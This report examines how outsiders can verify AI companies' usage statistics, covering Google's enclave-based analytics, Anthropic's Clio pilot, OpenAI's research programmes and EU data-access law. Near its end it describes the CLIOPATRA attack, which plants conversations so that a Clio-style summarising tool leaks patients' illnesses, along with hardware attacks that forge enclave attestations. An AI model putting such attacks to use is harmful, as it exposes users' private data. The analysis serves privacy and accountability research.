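Google supplies the prompt and the model's weights at run time, and the access policy doesn't specify either. Cheu and colleagues explain that their proof of differential privacy doesn't depend on what happens to each upload before the counting stage. Even if a developer wrote a prompt to single out one person, the noise would hide that person's answer. Tandon's slides describe this as "any prompt in" and a differentially private histogram out.

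This flexibility helps developers and does not harm privacy, but it leaves out the most important part of a usage claim, which is the question put to the model. A company could ask the model whether a user describes a specific plan for suicide, then publish the total as the share of users "in distress". The attestation would be valid, and nobody outside the company could discover that the question was narrower than the label. As McBain and colleagues' two estimates showed, the choice of question can change a figure far more than privacy noise would.

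The limit on reusing uploads makes it harder for a company to try several definitions and publish the most convenient one. If each upload can contribute to only one result, testing ten prompts requires ten batches of uploads, though a company with millions of users could easily collect them.

Google could close this gap by adding fingerprints of the prompt and the model to the access policy, which already fixes other settings. Phones attach the policy before they upload, so Google would have to choose its question before it had the data. This would work like the registered analysis plans in the Facebook election experiments, except that the hardware would enforce the plan. Developers would find it inconvenient.

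The design also makes the classifier's mistakes hard to measure, because nobody can read the Recorder transcripts. McBain and colleagues could compare their model's answers with those of human reviewers because WildChat is public, but Google would have to test Gemma on invented recordings or ones volunteers had agreed to share, which may be easier or harder to classify than the private ones. The choice of model is also limited. Tandon reports that Google's production analyses run only on ordinary processors with Gemma 3 4B, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs.

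### One upload or one person

Lagzdin and Ramage report a "user-level" ε of 1 for their chart of Recorder topics, meaning that the limit covers everything one person contributed. But according to Cheu and colleagues, the system protects each upload separately, so a person who sent seven uploads to the same analysis would have a total ε of 7.

The two statements agree if each person sends only one upload to an analysis. Cheu and colleagues say that protecting a user's data for a whole week requires careful attention to when devices upload. If each user has one phone that sends one upload a week, protecting that upload protects the user for the week.

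The enclave enforces the limit per upload, but the limit per user also depends on the upload schedule, which the phone controls. An outsider who checked only the access policy could therefore confirm the weaker per-upload guarantee but not the per-user guarantee in the blog post. Google planned to fix this by putting an identifier inside each encrypted upload, so that the enclave could group a person's uploads before counting them.

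### Who is in the data

The Recorder figures describe people who own a Pixel phone, use the app and agreed to share data. People who record confidential meetings may be less likely to agree, so business meetings may be under-represented. Google also writes the software that selects transcripts for upload, and the attestation of its servers doesn't cover that selection.

The designers considered how fake uploads could threaten privacy. One of their examples involves the cap on contributions, which the system estimates from the data. An attacker wants to know whether Alice's upload falls into one category, "normal", or into both "normal" and "embarrassing". The attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads in one category and 17 in both. If the system set the cap at exactly the 83rd-lowest number of categories per upload, the cap would be 1 if Alice's upload was only in "normal" and 2 if it was in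 both. The system therefore adds noise to this estimate too.

Noise protects Alice even when other uploads are fake, but fake uploads can still distort the statistic. If 375 of 250,000 genuine uploads showed suicidal intent, a company could lower the rate from 0.15% to 0.10% by adding 125,000 harmless fakes. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the key service does not prevent fabricated inputs.

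Google would find it harder to delete embarrassing records than companies using the other systems would, because its servers receive only encrypted transcripts. It could drop uploads at random, which would not change the measured rate much, or by something visible, such as when they arrived. This protection would not apply to a chatbot company that reads messages on its own servers to answer them, since the company could remove conversations before encrypting the rest. A company could avoid this problem by also running its chatbot inside enclaves, as Apple and Meta already do for some AI features that handle sensitive data.

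### Urania: finding subjects nobody asked about

Google researchers built Urania to find uses of chatbots that nobody had thought of, which counting the answers to a fixed question doesn't reveal. It sorts conversations into groups and gives each group a title. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages.

1. A program turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A differentially private method then finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, and the program assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It skips any group whose noisy size is too small.
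2. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
3. A language model writes a title and short description from those keywords alone, without seeing the conversations.

The final model can't reveal private information that isn't in its input, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model following instructions to leave out names. Clio, Anthropic's tool for the same job, does rely on such instructions. Like the Recorder system, Urania protects one record at a time.

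Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania found about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the strictest, it found about 300 groups and covered 8%. Tightening privacy slightly from the loosest setting reduced the number of groups by 11% but the topics covered by 36%. The team could not tell which topics had disappeared. This is a serious weakness for someone looking for an uncommon harm, because a missing topic might be one that nobody discussed or one that the privacy protection removed.

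The titles also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the comparison system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model acting as judge nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, suggest that Urania's summaries may be more focused. But both systems did poorly when a judge scored their summaries separately, averaging less than 1.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

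The privacy test was also weak. The team created 100 artificial conversations, including one about a medical matter, and ran each system with and without the medical one. An attacker tried to tell from the summaries whether the medical conversation had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. With 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Knop and Liu call the gap evidence of significantly stronger protection, which overstates the result.

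The test also used an ε of 21, at which the mathematical guarantee provides almost no protection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more carefully designed attack might do better against either system.

Google later used much stronger protection on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The total ε for everything they published was at most 0.04 per conversation. Random sampling helps keep ε this low because an observer can't be sure that a given conversation was in the sample. If each conversation has a 1% chance of selection, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 has an effective ε of about 0.04.

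The team sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups and found, for example, that nearly 80% of those in its "social and viral" category involved images of people. But the results don't describe image use as a whole, because the team removed conversations it couldn't classify and, in the recreational category, kept only groups that matched trends already reported in the press, on social media or in blog posts. A new or worrying use that nobody had written about would not appear. All the authors work at Google, and their description of the method does not mention an enclave. Tandon lists Urania-style clustering as future work for the enclave system, so readers of the image study have to trust that Google applied the protections it describes.

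### Signed results for tests of AI models

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from Cambridge University, proposes a way to test models that makes the result itself verifiable. As in OpenMined's trial with Anthropic, each side loads its encrypted material into an enclave, which runs the test. The enclave then produces an attestation containing the result and the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. This attestation goes into a public log. Users of the model can later receive an attestation with each reply, showing that the reply came from the tested model.

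The same method could tie a published usage figure to the exact prompt, classifier and records used to produce it, which Recorder's design does not do. It would expose a company that changed the total afterwards or misdescribed the question, but it would not show that the records were complete.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor without an enclave. At the measured speeds, the same amount of text would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the graphics processor. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The team expects graphics processors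 with enclave features to cut most of the extra cost.

### What physical access can do

All these guarantees depend on the processor's secrets staying protected. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract them cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. A separate attack, by a team at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a device that cost less than 50 euros to build.

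Chuang and colleagues obtained the key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestations. With it they could forge an attestation for any program, and they ran unprotected software that passed the checks. On AMD machines, which Recorder uses, they extracted a secret key from a program running inside the protected area. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 other researchers found a flaw that let a dishonest cloud host forge AMD attestations without physical access.

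The manufacturers replied that they had not promised to prevent such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published two days before Google's announcement, says the company does not plan to provide a fix. Intel (2025) took the same position on earlier attacks and advised customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. Security specialist Bruce Schneier disagreed in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), writing that physical access was "exactly the threat model" that enclaves were supposed to address.

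Which side is right depends on whom the enclave is meant to guard against. A bank that rents a server mainly fears hackers and curious staff, and a guarded data centre keeps most of them away from the hardware. But as *AMD SEV-SNP* explains, the design protects against the software the hosting company runs and relies on the company not to attack the hardware, although the same company usually controls both. In a study of an AI company that owns its servers, the company under suspicion would have unrestricted physical access to them.

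Such a company could forge an attestation for the approved program while running another that read the transcripts, left out records or returned a more favourable total. It would not need to tamper with every server, because a single stolen Intel key can be used to sign forged attestations for other machines. Nothing suggests that Google has done any of this, and a company that tried would risk exposure by its own staff. But the attestation could no longer prove that the company had run the approved program. Lagzdin and Ramage briefly acknowledge the problem by making their claims "subject to known weaknesses" in current enclaves.

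### Later fixes and neutral hosts

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix existing processors with a software update. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proper repair requires changes to the part of the processor that encrypts memory. AMD's new server chips, due to begin shipping in late 2026, may include such changes. WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils 6th Gen EPYC "Venice" Server Processors with Zen 6 Architecture* reports that the chips include protections against emerging physical attacks, but gives no details. AMD has also released fixes for a different physical flaw, though it still considers that flaw out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026).

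Google has responded by relying less on the hardware. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a method in which phones encrypt their numbers so that a server can add them up without decrypting any individual number. An attacker who broke into the enclave would find only encrypted contributions and the noisy total. However, each phone has to compute its own number, so the method does not yet replace the Recorder system, where a model on the server reads each transcript. Cryptographers have also developed proofs of correct computation that need no trusted hardware.

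Another solution is to run the enclave on a third party's machines. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud company. The host could still break into the enclave, but it would gain nothing by falsifying an AI company's statistics unless it had invested in that company or competed with it.

Researchers would then need to know who owned the machine they were using, which an ordinary attestation doesn't show. In July 2026 Intel engineers published a draft standard for signed statements of ownership, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). With such a statement, a researcher could confirm that an enclave was running on the neutral host's hardware. If the AI company owned the server, the statement would show only that the company had physical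 control of it.

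## Anthropic and OpenAI: company staff run outside researchers' questions

Google's Recorder system uses hardware to restrict what the company can do with people's transcripts. Anthropic took a simpler approach in 2026. Three outside teams wrote questions about the use of Claude, and Anthropic kept the conversations and ran the analysis for them. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. OpenAI also works with outside researchers, but it keeps more control over what they study and publish.

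### How Anthropic Insights works

The pilot used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, a tool Anthropic built for its own staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the method. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample. If the question has a fixed list of answers, the tool counts how often each one occurs. If it is open-ended, Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, and another program groups the summaries by meaning, much as Urania groups conversations. Claude then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group.

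The tool protects users' privacy in four ways. It instructs Claude to leave private details out of the summaries, and again out of the descriptions. It drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. The researcher receives only the remaining descriptions and the counts.

Tamkin and colleagues relied on these layers because they found it difficult to apply differential privacy to free text. They tested the layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A language model judged which texts contained private information, and it had correctly graded about 98% of 1,237 separate test examples.

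### How accurate it is

To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects, such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations and matched each group to one of the subjects. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The team thought the lower accuracy was partly due to Claude's reluctance to write realistic examples.

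This test was easier than real use because Clio had the correct list of subjects for the final step and each artificial conversation was generated from a single narrow topic. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one group.

Anthropic's staff also read 200 real conversations and compared them with Claude's summaries. The summaries were accurate for 93 of the 100 conversations chosen at random and 98 of the 100 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged. The result for the random sample is consistent with a true rate of about 86% to 97%. When a long conversation contained several requests, Claude sometimes left some out of its summary, and it tended to keep the more harmful ones.

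These checks mostly concerned what a conversation was about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the accuracy figures from the 2024 tests in support of results about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because the tests did not cover such questions. Several of the pilot's main findings are about these subjects.

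The appendix also describes how a badly designed question can produce unsupported findings, because Claude will answer even if the conversation contains no relevant evidence. If asked about each user's attitude to running, it might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will report one in each. The instructions for naming groups also favour labels that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be called "uncredentialed legal advice".

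Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure how common something is, and recommends questions with a fixed list of answers instead. A group labelled "users in crisis" would be poor evidence for or against a figure such as OpenAI's 0.15%.

### From proposal to results

Anthropic began the pilot in February 2026 with Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic already knew all three and trusted them to cope with an unfinished process. Each team proposed its own questions, and Anthropic's researchers helped adapt them for the tool.

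The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check whether Claude's answers made sense. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the final questions on about 250,000 conversations for each team, from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, the general chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool.

The samples left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers, who include many of the people using Claude at work. METR's results therefore can't show how much time Claude Code saves programmers whose employers provide it through a business account. METR's sample was narrower still, because it included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

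The trial runs on WildChat were only partly successful. People use Claude less for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by rewording a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

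That restriction had one advantage, since a team that gets a single run on the real data can't try ten definitions and publish the most striking result. Anthropic's own researchers can still do this, and the pilot doesn't limit how they choose the figures the company itself publishes.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's staff read every group description before passing it on. The table shows how much they redacted or removed.

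| Team | Share of groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33%, not counting one question removed entirely | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld only those that revealed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Withholding them is a reasonable precaution, since a public list of successful tricks would help people repeat them. Anthropic also told the teams which groups it had changed and why. But many of the harms that outsiders worry about are rare compared with the share removed. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, the 4.28% removed is about 10,700, while a harm that appears in 0.15% would account for 375. The removals also affected the groups that would matter most to a researcher studying how Claude's safeguards fail. Anthropic could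 protect the details and still help such a researcher by replacing each description with a neutral label and keeping the count.

According to a footnote in the appendix, Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had led to misleading descriptions. The footnote doesn't identify the question. The explanation is plausible, since wording can easily distort the tool's output, but Oxford could not read the conversations to check it. Anthropic could instead have sent the results with a warning and let Oxford decide whether to use them.

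### What the three teams found

Stanford's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (November 2026), reports that 56% of assessable conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly gave AI low-stakes tasks. Humans led the work in 72% of conversations, and Claude explained or taught something in 67% of those assessed.

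Anthropic had summarised the first result in August as "over half of Claude conversations", leaving out the word "assessable". If Claude could assess only 80% of the conversations, for example, 56% of those would be about 45% of the total. Claude also decided which tasks were consequential. If it exaggerates what is at stake, the figure is too high, and detecting the error would require reading the conversations.

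In Oxford's early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. These patterns may be real, but Claude rated both sides of each conversation. If it rates friendly exchanges generously, it may score both the user and itself as warmer than a human reader would, which would strengthen the measured link.

METR is studying how much time Claude Code saves and whether newer models save more. It compares the time a task took with AI to Claude's estimate of how long the task would have taken without it. METR checked Claude's estimates against known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

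A correlation between Claude's time estimates and the true times doesn't establish how much time AI saves. Suppose a task takes three hours without AI, one hour with an older model and 45 minutes with a newer one. The true speedups are 3 and 4. If Claude doubles every estimate of the time without AI, its estimates will still correlate perfectly with the true times, but the speedups will come out as 6 and 8. The comparison between models will still be right, since the newer one will still look a third faster. It would be wrong if people gave the newer model harder tasks and Claude overestimated hard tasks by more than easy ones.

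METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, published in February 2026, estimated people's working time from the messages they had typed. Software can confuse these with messages that an AI agent wrote. The study's author read 100 of these messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. METR could not make this kind of check in the pilot because it had no access to individual messages.

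Oxford and METR do not appear to have published their studies. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic's page still listed both write-ups as unfinished, so their findings are known mainly from Anthropic's summary. Anthropic has released the data it gave all three teams, so anyone can reanalyse the counts.

### The privacy test and a published attack

Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave the group descriptions to privacy researchers at Imperial College London and asked them to identify users. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained distinctive phrases from the software.

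In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies, which will also hide more uncommon uses. The Imperial result is encouraging, but the test lasted only two weeks, and the data will stay public while attackers' tools improve.

The Imperial researchers worked from finished descriptions, so they did not test the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, which involves planting conversations beforehand. *CLIOPATRA* tested it on its own copy of Clio, using invented medical patients. With about 1,000 conversations, the attack reliably recovered the illness of up to 65% of the patients, depending on which models ran the tool. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models running the tool, it succeeded for only about 2%, but in those cases the answer was always right. Clio's automated privacy check did not flag any of the descriptions that revealed an illness. The attack was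 less reliable against Google's Urania, though one of the paper's three authors works at Google.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and planted conversations would have to be selected at random and then pass human review. *CLIOPATRA* argues that a researcher on the study, or someone they know, could know its design in advance. Anthropic's defence is therefore weaker against people connected to the study.

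Anthropic's published threat model covers outsiders, people who plant conversations and malicious researchers. Anthropic classifies attempts to skew a study's findings as a matter of research integrity rather than privacy, and the threat model does not cover the possibility that Anthropic itself might skew them. But Anthropic does say in it that an unflattering finding about how people use Claude is a research result and not a privacy harm. Researchers could quote that statement if the company ever cited privacy to withhold an embarrassing result.

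### OpenAI's usage paper

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT use, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and used language models to classify one message from each. The study did not take questions from outside teams. Six of its seven authors had positions at OpenAI, some alongside university posts.

The paper gives much more detail about its method than OpenAI's post on suicidal intent does. It includes most of the classifiers' instructions and compares their decisions with those of human reviewers on WildChat. The authors also released their classifications of 100,000 WildChat messages. Outsiders can therefore test the classifiers, though they can't repeat the count on ChatGPT's own records.

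The paper's sample left out people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of sharing messages for training, people who were not logged in, banned accounts and deleted conversations. One of the paper's most quoted results is that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The authors contrasted this with a report that ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. Teenagers may use ChatGPT differently from adults, and people may be more likely to delete a conversation about a painful subject, so the share of such messages across all users could be higher.

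Programming makes up a larger share of use on Claude than on ChatGPT, but the size of the gap depends on whether non-work messages are counted. In an Anthropic study, 33% of work-related Claude conversations concerned programming. Technical help, which includes programming, made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025, about a third of the Claude figure. Chatterji and colleagues report that programming accounted for 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages, about an eighth of the Claude figure, but most ChatGPT use is not for work.

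The study also used a data clean room to compare how people in different jobs use ChatGPT. An outside vendor gathered public information on the employment and education of about 130,000 users. To analyse it, the authors needed approval from a committee of six co-authors and then from the data partner, which allowed only results covering at least 100 users. The clean room kept OpenAI's researchers from seeing individual employment records, and the vendor deleted the employment data afterwards. The clean room did not give anyone outside the study access to ChatGPT data.

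### Signals and the Economic Research Exchange

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched Signals, a set of public statistics on ChatGPT use that it plans to update every quarter. The statistics cover growth, regional differences, and use at work and elsewhere. Adler had asked for similar regular reports on users' mental health, which Signals doesn't measure. OpenAI chooses the statistics and limits them to consumer accounts. It says it protects them with differential privacy, but its launch document doesn't give the privacy budget.

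In June, OpenAI (2026) announced the Economic Research Exchange, which accepts outside proposals. Under the call for proposals (OpenAI, 2026), each selected project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The researcher or assistant must do the analysis, so the Exchange is closer to a secure research environment than to a system in which company staff run researchers' queries. OpenAI says it will not share conversations under any circumstances.

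OpenAI favours proposals that match its economics team's priorities, such as the effects of AI on jobs, small businesses and education. Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but must share interim findings and publish through OpenAI's review process, which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The last criterion is vague enough to let the company argue over how a researcher presents an unfavourable result. By August, OpenAI had listed 14 researchers or teams in the first group.

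| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who does the analysis | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Outside teams that Anthropic selected | Anthropic runs Claude on the conversations, and the team studies the counts | The team, after Anthropic reviews the draft |
| 2025 ChatGPT paper | The authors, nearly all at OpenAI | The authors | The authors |
| Signals | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
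| Economic Research Exchange | Outside researchers whose proposals OpenAI selected | The researcher or an assistant, on data OpenAI approved | The researcher, through OpenAI's review process |

Anthropic's agreements also limit its review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, confidential information and research accuracy. They allow the teams to publish findings that are inconvenient for the company. Anthropic says it asked for some corrections to how the teams described its tool. Nicholas had recommended that a neutral third party choose the researchers, but neither company has done this.

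### What outsiders gain and what they must accept

The computation for an outside researcher's query can be fast. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a basic run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, which would put a run on 250,000 at about $122. The human work took much longer. Anthropic called the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and six months passed between the first partnerships and the August results. That was still shorter than the twenty months Social Science One waited for Facebook's data.

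The method also protects users' privacy, because researchers never see a conversation. It lets outside researchers ask questions the company might not have thought of. Oxford researchers, for example, found that the patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment in Claude conversations resembled those in a study of ordinary web browsing.

For checking a usage claim, the most valuable feature is that the outside team writes the definition. A team with this kind of access to ChatGPT's logs could decide for itself what counts as suicidal intent, then compare its result with OpenAI's 0.15%. This, together with a contractual right to publish, would make it harder for the company to rely on a convenient definition or suppress an unwelcome answer.

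But the team would have to trust the company with everything else. In the pilot, Anthropic picked the partners, drew the samples, ran its own model and reviewed the output. If it had left out some conversations or changed a count, the teams would probably not have noticed, though nothing suggests that it did. The tool in fact often describes minor problems in harsh terms, which tends to make Claude look worse but also gives Anthropic a ready reason to dismiss an embarrassing finding.

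METR's project overlapped with a study by Anthropic of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If the two reach similar conclusions, a mistake in either team's statistics is less likely, but the records could still have a problem because Anthropic supplies them to both teams.

Anthropic could let outsiders check more without releasing any conversations. Its staff read 200 conversations to test Clio in 2024, and an independent reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules could do the same for each new study. The reviewer could tell Stanford whether Claude had exaggerated the stakes, or tell Oxford whether its missing question had gone wrong. The reviewer would have to draw the sample from the full logs, because a dishonest company could otherwise choose which 200 conversations to show.

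## The EU Digital Services Act: a legal right to ask for platform and ChatGPT data

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outside researchers they worked with, and either company could end its programme, as social media companies have done. Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle a year later, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to request data from online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025 that right has covered companies' internal records, but nearly a year later regulators had apparently not approved any requests for them. The right will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

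### Who may ask, and who decides

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data, which Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Researchers who want data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts, apply directly to the company. Those who want internal data apply to a regulator and must qualify as "vetted researchers". Most chatbot conversations are private, so a study of them would need the second route.

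Article 40, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets the conditions for vetting. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure and must promise to publish their results free of charge. They must show that they need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce them. These risks include harm to users' mental well-being, so a study of suicidal intent among ChatGPT's European users could qualify.

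The Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, decides on requests. For most of the large services, that country is Ireland. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country. That coordinator gives an initial opinion, but the one in the company's country makes the final decision.

A coordinator that approves an application sends the company a formal demand called a reasoned request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the request must state when access begins and ends, how the company must provide it, what the research is about and which data it covers. The coordinator also publishes an overview of each request, so the public could notice if an approved study never appeared. The regulation doesn't require coordinators to publish anything about the applications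 they reject.

### Objections and deadlines

A company can object to a request only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that providing access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative that would still serve the study's purpose. Commercial sensitivity is not an automatic reason for refusal under the delegated regulation, but the coordinator may impose stricter conditions on access because of it.

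The regulation also weakens Facebook's argument to Social Science One that European privacy law prevented it from sharing data about individuals. Article 40 creates a legal obligation, which gives the company a lawful basis for supplying personal data. The researchers still need a lawful basis of their own.

If the company disagrees with the coordinator's ruling on its objection, it can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator may decline to take part, and the mediator can't impose a result. If mediation fails, the coordinator's ruling stands, though the company can still go to court.

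| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides whether to send a reasoned request | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Company objects | 15 days |
| Coordinator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If each step takes the full time allowed, the process lasts 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. That excludes public holidays, any extension and the time the company has to deliver the data. A chatbot company may replace its main model in that time, so a researcher who wants to study a particular model would have to request older records, which may no longer exist.

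### Data catalogues and documentation

Researchers can't easily request data they don't know about, as the Facebook election experiments showed. The delegated regulation therefore requires each company to publish a catalogue of the data researchers may request. The catalogue should cover, in particular, data on the risks the company has identified in its annual risk assessment.

The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may ask for data that it omits. The regulation's examples of data they might request include records of what individual users saw and did, results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. A company that provides data must also supply the documents needed to understand them, such as codebooks and change logs.

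Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial" in a talk on September 16, 2026, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. GESIS plans to monitor the catalogues publicly.

Companies can also argue about what counts as data, because neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platforms interpret it narrowly, as aggregated and anonymised figures in predefined datasets. For a chatbot, the interpretation could determine whether a researcher receives conversations or only counts from the company's own classifier. A researcher who received only OpenAI's weekly counts of users with suicidal intent could check the arithmetic behind the 0.15% figure, but could not test OpenAI's definition of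 suicidal intent.

### Which methods the rules allow

Under the delegated regulation, a company can send the data to the researchers or put it in a secure research environment run by the company or a third party. The regulation also allows "other access modalities", a phrase broad enough to cover running code that researchers submit or running queries on their behalf. Companies may suggest a method, but the coordinator chooses one for each study.

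Of the four methods, the rules favour the secure research environment, the only one they regulate in detail. To protect the data, its operator must restrict researchers to the data in their request and log their access. The environment must also have enough computing power for the study. The regulation doesn't mention differential privacy or hardware enclaves, though a coordinator could presumably require either if the study could still achieve its aims.

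A company can't impose such limits by itself. It may not stop researchers from using standard analytical tools unless the reasoned request includes that restriction. OpenAI could propose that researchers work only through a tool like Anthropic Insights, but the coordinator would have to agree. The coordinator could instead require an environment run by a third party, which would keep the company from altering the results.

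### The first year of requests

The delegated regulation took effect on October 29, 2025, according to *Technical conditions and procedures* from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. In the first week, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of algorithms, applied for data about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google Search. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many read the summary and stay on Google. AlgorithmWatch fears that newspapers and other websites will lose the visitors who pay for their work.

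Documentation could matter a great deal in such a study. Suppose that 1,000 searches produce an AI summary, and that 80 of them lead to a click on an outside website and 120 to a click on another Google page. A column labelled "clicks" might give a rate of 20%, although only 8% of the searches led to an outside website. A good codebook would define which clicks the column counts.

Coordinators have been slow to decide. The 80 working days for the earliest applications ran out in late February 2026, when researchers expected the first decisions (*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*). By May 19, coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026,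 *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

Accounts from September conflict on whether AlgorithmWatch had been granted vetted access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is "already using" it to investigate AI Overviews. Twelve days later, Weller said that coordinators had not approved any application for internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention the case only in passing, and AlgorithmWatch's own announcements describe a request but no approval. Weller's statement is more specific, although it comes from notes an audience member took during the talk. AlgorithmWatch was therefore more likely still waiting for approval, more than ten months after it applied.

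Part of the delay comes from how carefully coordinators review applications. Weller said they go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. Applicants also need data management plans and privacy assessments, and must apply separately for each platform, so comparing ChatGPT with Google Search would require two applications. This work favours well-funded teams. *Research opportunities and challenges* describes a circular problem in which researchers need data access to win a grant, but need money to pursue access.

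### Penalties over public data

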